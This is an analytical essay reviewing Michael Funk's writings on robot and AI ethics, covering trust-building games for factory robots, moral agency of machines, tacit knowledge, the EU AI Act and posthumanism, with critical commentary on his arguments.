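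Funk had used a similar method on the word "life". In *From Buzz to Burst* (Funk, Steizinger and colleagues, 2019), a review of literature and concepts, he and three co-authors examined debates about synthetic biology, in which researchers try to design and build organisms. They found that people use "life" inconsistently, as a buzzword, an everyday concept and a theoretical concept. They also weighed the pros and cons of metaphors, which Funk had discussed in a 2017 talk on "living machines". The ethical risk is similar to the one with "autonomy". A biologist may call a modified bacterium alive because it has a metabolism, and a listener may conclude that it deserves protection, or that its maker is playing God. Sorting out the meanings shows when two people are arguing about different things, although it doesn't settle what anyone owes to a bacterium.

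### Can anyone standardise robot ethics?

By 2020, regulators were drafting guidelines for AI. In *What is robot ethics*, a paper for that year's Robophilosophy conference, Funk asked whether ethics could be standardised at all. He began by distinguishing the meanings of "robot ethics".

A practical answer comes from another paper for the same conference, *Gamification of Trust in HRI?* (Funk, Dieber and colleagues, 2020), where HRI stands for human-robot interaction. Funk, Coeckelbergh and two engineers from the Austrian research company JOANNEUM Research think that engineers can translate some ethical requirements, such as respect for privacy, into technical standards. But they think nobody can standardise the practice of working beside a robot, because people have to deal quickly with conflicts that no one planned for. They call this practice unstandardisable by definition, which makes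 their answer too easy. A hospital, for example, can standardise part of the practice by requiring that a named person hear every complaint about a robot within a day, and still leave the decision to her.

### Learning to trust a robot by playing with it

That paper is mainly about trust, which Funk and colleagues distinguish from trustworthiness and credibility. Trust is what people feel towards a robot, and trustworthiness is whether they have good reasons to trust it. Credibility is an engineering term, and a robot has it if its makers followed accepted technical guidelines. Shoppers rely on something like credibility when they buy food they cannot inspect, and Funk and colleagues expect a certified robot to gain some initial trust in a similar way.

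The rest has to come from experience, so they propose games in which workers get to know a robot without pressure to be productive. In the simplest game, players watch the robot, answer quizzes and find out how close they can get before it stops. In the next, they take turns with it on a production line. In the last, they work on the same part at the same time and test the robot by behaving irrationally. The authors expect some frustration and call it the "Annoying Valley", after Masahiro Mori's "Uncanny Valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They think people would not gain real trust without such setbacks.

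They point out that a robot's behaviour depends on the program it is running, so a worker who has learned to trust one program has no good reason to trust the next one on the same machine. The game therefore has to be part of the application that people will actually use.

The paper has no participants or results. Funk and colleagues describe a model and a planned use case, and they present the idea that games build trust as a hypothesis. They use "trustworthy" in two ways. In the philosophical part, it means that people *should* trust a robot. In the engineering part, it means that users are willing to rely on a system because of their experience with it, even if its makers built it unprofessionally. A dangerous robot that had avoided causing harm only by luck would therefore be trustworthy in the engineering sense but not in the philosophical one.

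The difference matters for the games because, if the aim is to make workers trust the robot, an employer could use a well-designed game to make them comfortable with a bad machine. A better game would make people trust good robots more and bad ones less, and an experiment would have to include both kinds to test this. Funk and his colleagues see part of the danger, since they ask how anyone can play freely in a factory where the employer wants a return on the time. They also leave open where a productive error ends and a dangerous accident begins, which a company would have to settle before it let workers provoke a robot on purpose.

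## What do his textbooks and essays say about moral machines and AI regulation?

Funk began his 2020 paper on standards by distinguishing the meanings of "robot ethics", and he returned to them in the textbook *Roboter- und KI-Ethik* ("Robot and AI Ethics"), which the University of Vienna lists under 2022. It is the first volume of *Grundlagen der Technikethik*. The second, *Angewandte Ethik und Technikbewertung* (Funk, 2022), covers how to judge a technology and who is responsible when it fails. In the third, *Computer und Gesellschaft* (Funk, 2023), he treats robots and AI as a social challenge. *Künstliche Intelligenz, Verkörperung und Autonomie* ("Artificial Intelligence, Embodiment and Autonomy"), also from 2023, is almost certainly the fourth. *Ethik künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", 2023) is a separate book. The title of its second chapter, *KI-Ethik* (Funk,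 2023), includes the question "Warum jetzt?" ("Why now?").

Funk wrote the second volume for working engineers, computer scientists and humanities scholars, and for interested lay readers. His examples include a combat robot that fires live ammunition, a care robot that "steals" jobs, and the question of whether a robot may lie. He introduces two ways of reaching a judgement, by deducing it from a general principle or by comparing the case with similar ones. To decide whether a robot may lie, a reader might start from a rule against deception, or might ask whether a nurse may tell a confused patient a comforting untruth and then whether it matters that a machine says it instead.

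### Four meanings of one phrase

In the first volume, Funk separates four meanings of "robot and AI ethics" and gives each a chapter. The four meanings depend on a distinction between morality, ethics and codes, which he repeats in *Zwischen AI Act und Posthumanismus* (Funk, 2024), one of two essays on AI that he published in Innsbruck. He defines morality as the habits, good or bad, by which a group lives. Ethics includes the reasoning about those habits, and a code is an explicit list of norms, such as the Hippocratic oath. A robot that behaved well might not be able to justify its actions, and a robot that followed a code might neither behave well nor be able to justify what it did.

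Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is a useful illustration, though it appeared four years after Funk's book. "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that Microsoft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

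| Meaning of "robot and AI ethics" | A question about Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|
| A philosophical discipline | Is it right to put human control first, and which humans should have it? |
| Whether machines can and may act morally | Does a model that accepts shutdown do something good, or does it only work as designed? |
| Whether machines can and may argue ethically | May a model argue that one of the rules is wrong? |
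| Which rules machines must follow | What should a model do if two people with authority over it disagree? |

Microsoft's draft is an answer to the question in the last row. In his chapter on rules, Funk uses two examples, the code of conduct of the VDI (the association of German engineers) and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. An engineer can read the VDI's code, agree with it and feel ashamed of breaking it, whereas Asimov's laws are for the robots themselves. Microsoft's draft looks more like Asimov's laws, because models are supposed to follow it, but people at Microsoft have to train the models and answer for the result. If Funk is right that machines cannot bear responsibility, the draft is really a code for engineers, even though Microsoft addresses it to models.

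### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Funk holds that people belong at the centre of ethics, a position he calls "methodical" anthropocentrism. The second chapter of *Angewandte Ethik und Technikbewertung* is headed "Mittelpunkt Mensch!" ("People at the centre!"). In the last part of the chapter, he asks what defenders of moral machines tacitly assume.

His essay on the AI Act, which refers back to this chapter, suggests an answer. Funk distinguishes two kinds of anthropocentrism. One is a dogmatic worldview that puts human beings first. The other is a method in which ethics starts with people because people do ethics, in human language and for one another. A philosopher who wants to leave anthropocentrism behind is still a human being writing to change how other human beings think. Funk says this about posthumanists, but it applies equally to anyone who publishes a defence of moral machines.

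This is a fair point about where ethics starts, but it doesn't settle who can be a moral agent. Only people write laws against cruelty to animals, but that doesn't mean animals can't suffer. A machine might be a moral agent even though people began the debate about it. Funk needs another reason, and he keeps returning to the idea that people make machines and are responsible for them. He quotes the philosopher Hans Lenk, who wrote in 1994 that a computerised decision system could not become a fully responsible moral person, even if it learned well enough.

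The German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues the other side on practical grounds. In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*, Misselhorn (2018) defends machine ethics as an ethics for machines, and not only for the people who use them. She argues that machines face more moral decisions as they become more autonomous. She begins with a simple case, a robot vacuum cleaner that comes across a beetle on the carpet. The machine will either suck the beetle up or go round it, and its owner may not be there to decide.

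In 2014, Funk used an argument that supports Misselhorn's position. He quoted Janich's premise that nobody can foresee the unforeseeable. If so, the makers of the vacuum cleaner can't settle every case in advance, and they have to build in some general way of deciding. They remain responsible for that choice, as Lenk would insist, so a machine can need moral rules without being responsible for anything. For simple machines, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call them "agents".

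Janina Loh, who organised the 2018 robophilosophy conference with Funk and Coeckelbergh, has a broader view of the field. In *Roboterethik*, Loh discusses robots both as moral agents and as moral objects, which people might treat rightly or wrongly, and considers whether robots have moral value and should have rights. The book also covers "inclusive" approaches, whose supporters question the sharp line between human beings, as the only moral agents in the strict sense, and everything else.

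None of Funk's four meanings is specifically about what people owe to robots. That question can fit under the meaning that refers to a philosophical discipline, but the other three are about what machines can, may or must do. If a man kicks a robot dog in front of a child who loves it, people can still ask whether he did wrong, even if they all agree that the dog is not a moral agent.

### Why "Künstliche Intelligenz" misleads

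In the earlier Innsbruck essay, *Nichtwissen ist Macht!* (Funk) ("Not knowing is power!"), Funk explains more fully what he thinks machines lack. The title reverses the saying "knowledge is power", which goes back to Francis Bacon.

Funk begins by objecting to the German translation of "artificial intelligence". In English, he writes, "artificial" can mean technological, and "intelligence" can mean clever behaviour or the processing of information, as in Central Intelligence Agency. The German *Intelligenz* suggests only clever behaviour, so *Künstliche Intelligenz* sounds like an artificial copy of human abilities. He thinks the term should mean "technical information processing".

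This is right about the German word but too favorable about the English one. John McCarthy and the other researchers who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 wanted machines to simulate human intelligence. They didn't mean "intelligence" in the sense of gathering information, as in the CIA's name. English speakers probably imagine a clever machine too.

The new name also supports Funk's view of chatbots. He compares them to radios, because both are media through which people communicate with other people. In his view, a chatbot reproduces patterns from human conversation rather than speaking, and without those conversations a computer could not produce anything people would recognise as language. He concludes that radios and chatbots differ only by degree in meaningful communication.

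The radio comparison is useful against a company that blames "the AI" for an insult its chatbot produced, since people chose the training data and put the system into service. But a radio transmits words that someone chose, while a chatbot can produce an explanation or a proof that nobody has written before, which makes it hard to say which person is speaking. A chatbot's dependence on earlier conversation doesn't show that it can't speak either, because children also learn to talk only where other people already do. Funk needs a difference between how children and machines learn, and he turns to Polanyi for one.

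### What a society knows without saying it

Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* came out in 1958 but wasn't translated into German until 2023. Funk takes from it the idea that a skill passes from master to apprentice by example, so a tradition can die out with the people who practise it. He also borrows Polanyi's warning about "explaining away", which means denying that a practice works when accepted concepts can't explain how it could. Funk worries that the concepts of computer science and data analysis now have this effect. People who think of knowledge as something a computer can process will overlook the rest, which is the "not knowing" of his title.

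He draws the result as an iceberg. The small tip is what people can state explicitly, and the much larger part below is personal knowledge. The base is broad because different communities have different traditions. Knowledge ranges from silent gestures at the bottom to formal logic at the top. At the bottom, ethics is an art of living that people practise in how they treat one another. Further up, it is a search for reasons that hold for everyone, and at the tip it is metaethics, the formal analysis of moral language. Funk therefore speaks of several ethics of AI, and he thinks that people have more moral knowledge than they can put into ethical terms.

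The iceberg also clarifies his position on moral machines. He thinks machine learning can replace metaethics and similar formal work especially easily. In the later essay, he writes that an academic ethics that turned itself into an "ethical automaton" would deserve to be replaced by a machine. He therefore allows that machines could take over a good part of ethical argument, but denies that they could do more than simulate part of a moral life.

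His division between replaceable and irreplaceable knowledge is less secure than the iceberg picture suggests. He quotes Polanyi as saying that scientists need connoisseurship even to assess a mathematical theory. If that is true, there is personal knowledge at the tip of the iceberg too, and machines that do good mathematics must either manage without it or acquire something equivalent. Either way, Funk can't assume that machines are unable to do a task just because people use personal knowledge to do it. He acknowledges that the argument about bodily skills that critics such as Hubert Dreyfus made in the 1970s seems outdated in the age of machine learning. But he insists that the difference is still one of kind, and his examples, such as intuition and creativity, are the abilities in dispute.

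In his political argument, Funk calls the variety of personal knowledge part of the "critical infrastructure" of a democracy, a phrase officials normally use for things like power grids. His best support is a historical example from Polanyi. In the eighteenth century, the doctrine of political freedom spread from England to France and then around the world, but the art of using that freedom did not, because people could learn it only from a tradition. Funk adds that people who grew up under a one-party dictatorship can't acquire this art immediately when they get a liberal constitution. He suspects it takes several generations.

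He fears that a society that values only what computers do well will let such skills decline. Machines could then replace its members more easily, and companies or foreign governments could predict and steer them. The argument is about what people stop practising, so it would hold even if machines became excellent at ethics. If members of a parliament let a chatbot work out every compromise, they might pass better laws for a while but forget how to compromise. But the essay contains no data on whether people who use AI lose such skills, and some might learn to argue better by practising with a machine.

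Funk also raises a difficulty for his own view when he asks whether reprehensible ways of life have their own personal knowledge. They surely do, since officials who take bribes can teach a newcomer whom to trust and what to leave unsaid without writing anything down. A democracy therefore can't protect personal knowledge just because it is personal. It has to decide which traditions to keep, and it needs explicit arguments to do that openly.

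### The AI Act and the checklist

In the later essay, Funk compares ethics to a figure skater leaning into a curve and describes four tensions it must withstand to keep its balance. Companies use ethics for lobbying, and guidelines reduce it to ticking boxes. Philosophers withdraw into an ivory tower. The fourth tension is between a narrow humanism, perhaps too European and too male, and a posthumanism that would remove human beings from the centre altogether.

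Funk's main example of rules from above is the European Union's AI Act. He finds three ideas in it that are familiar from technology assessment. Regulators look at particular applications rather than AI in general. They require human oversight, which fits Lenk's view that a computer can't carry moral responsibility. They also ask manufacturers to manage risks, including misuse. Funk welcomes the side effect that people who teach ethics to engineers no longer have to explain what the subject is for.

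His summary of the law is not quite accurate. He writes that it centres on "unacceptable high-risk" systems, which combines two separate categories. The Act bans a short list of practices as unacceptable, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, for example in hiring, if their makers meet a set of requirements. The difference matters for his criticism because the Act requires assessments and documents mainly from the makers of high-risk systems.

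Funk objects that someone may tick the boxes for fairness and trustworthiness and think they have met their moral responsibility. He also worries that Europeans who export their guidelines could repeat colonial habits by ignoring what other cultures know about living well. "Guidelines don't listen", he writes. He does not want to abolish them, though, and thinks they are part of an engineer's responsibility as long as they go together with moral skill.

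That is sensible, but he overstates it when he writes that anyone who reduces AI ethics to ticking off guidelines ultimately violates human rights. A lazy compliance officer may do her job badly without violating anyone's rights. He also neglects the value of checklists, which surgeons and pilots use because even skilled people forget things.

Some of Funk's evidence is about self-regulation rather than binding law. He quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher on the politics of AI, who objects that self-regulation lets companies decide what ethical AI means for everyone else. But the AI Act is binding on companies, so her objection is a reason for having it. Funk himself notes that industry plays voluntary ethics off against binding law.

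He has a better case when he complains that the Act focuses too much on risk. He follows Barbara Prainsack and Nikolaus Forgó, who argued in 2024 that regulators should also consider a technology's public benefit. Drug regulators already weigh benefits against risks, so the idea is workable. Weighing them for AI would be harder, because a general chatbot has thousands of uses instead of a stated one like a medicine's. Funk wants citizens to debate which uses of AI they hope for, but he doesn't say how the result should enter the law.

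Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026).

### Posthumanism and responsibility

Transhumanists want to overcome human nature by technical means, whereas posthumanists want to overcome humanism. Funk discusses two feminist posthumanists, Karen Barad and Rosi Braidotti.

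Barad holds that matter acts and has a history, and criticises the physicist Niels Bohr for thinking only of human beings when he wrote "we". Funk thinks Barad is right to question the scientist who claims to observe the world from outside it. But he argues that if all matter acts, it is no longer clear what a particular person has done, which courts need to find out. He also thinks that human-made machines would then be at least as important as other people. Funk also values Braidotti's criticism of Eurocentrism, but he sees a similar danger in her idea of "becoming-machine", because nobody is responsible for technology if people may no longer be singled out as its makers.

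The objection about responsibility is strong. If a bank's software turns down customers because of where they live, those customers need to know who chose the software and who can change it, and hearing that agency is everywhere doesn't help them. The objection about importance is weaker. A river can shape its banks without having the moral standing of a person, so someone can say that matter "acts" and still rank people above machines. Funk insists on separating "is" from "ought", and he should allow Barad the same separation. He can point out that Barad already makes a moral claim by extending the responsible "we" to non-human agents, but sharing responsibility doesn't imply having equal worth.

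His charge of a "posthumanist fallacy" is more original. He argues that posthumanists who treat a computer as a moral agent raise the status of formal, calculating reason, which is what they dislike about humanism. This argument works against people who admire machines for their reasoning, but not against those who want to include machines in the moral community for other reasons, such as the attachments people form to them.

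Funk also argues that anyone who puts energy into equal standing for machines has to justify neglecting war, environmental destruction, threats to privacy and discrimination by opaque systems. But people can work on more than one problem, and the argument would count equally against most of philosophy.

In the two essays, Funk mentions superintelligence only in a list of dogmatic attitudes, where he classes belief in it, like transhumanism, as a mythology. He also describes the fear of superior machines as a failing of unworldly experts. He does not argue whether such machines are possible, and he gives no view on catastrophic risk from AI in either essay.

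Funk later published more specialised papers, including one on personal knowledge in social robotics in 2024 and one on sharing smart-meter data in 2025. Smart-meter data is a good test of the ideas in his essays. A smart meter records a household's electricity use at short intervals, and the readings can show when people get up or go on holiday. In *Nichtwissen ist Macht!*, Funk defended privacy, arguing that surveillance can stifle how people learn from one another. But the same readings can help a network operator match supply to demand, the kind of public benefit he thinks the AI Act neglects.
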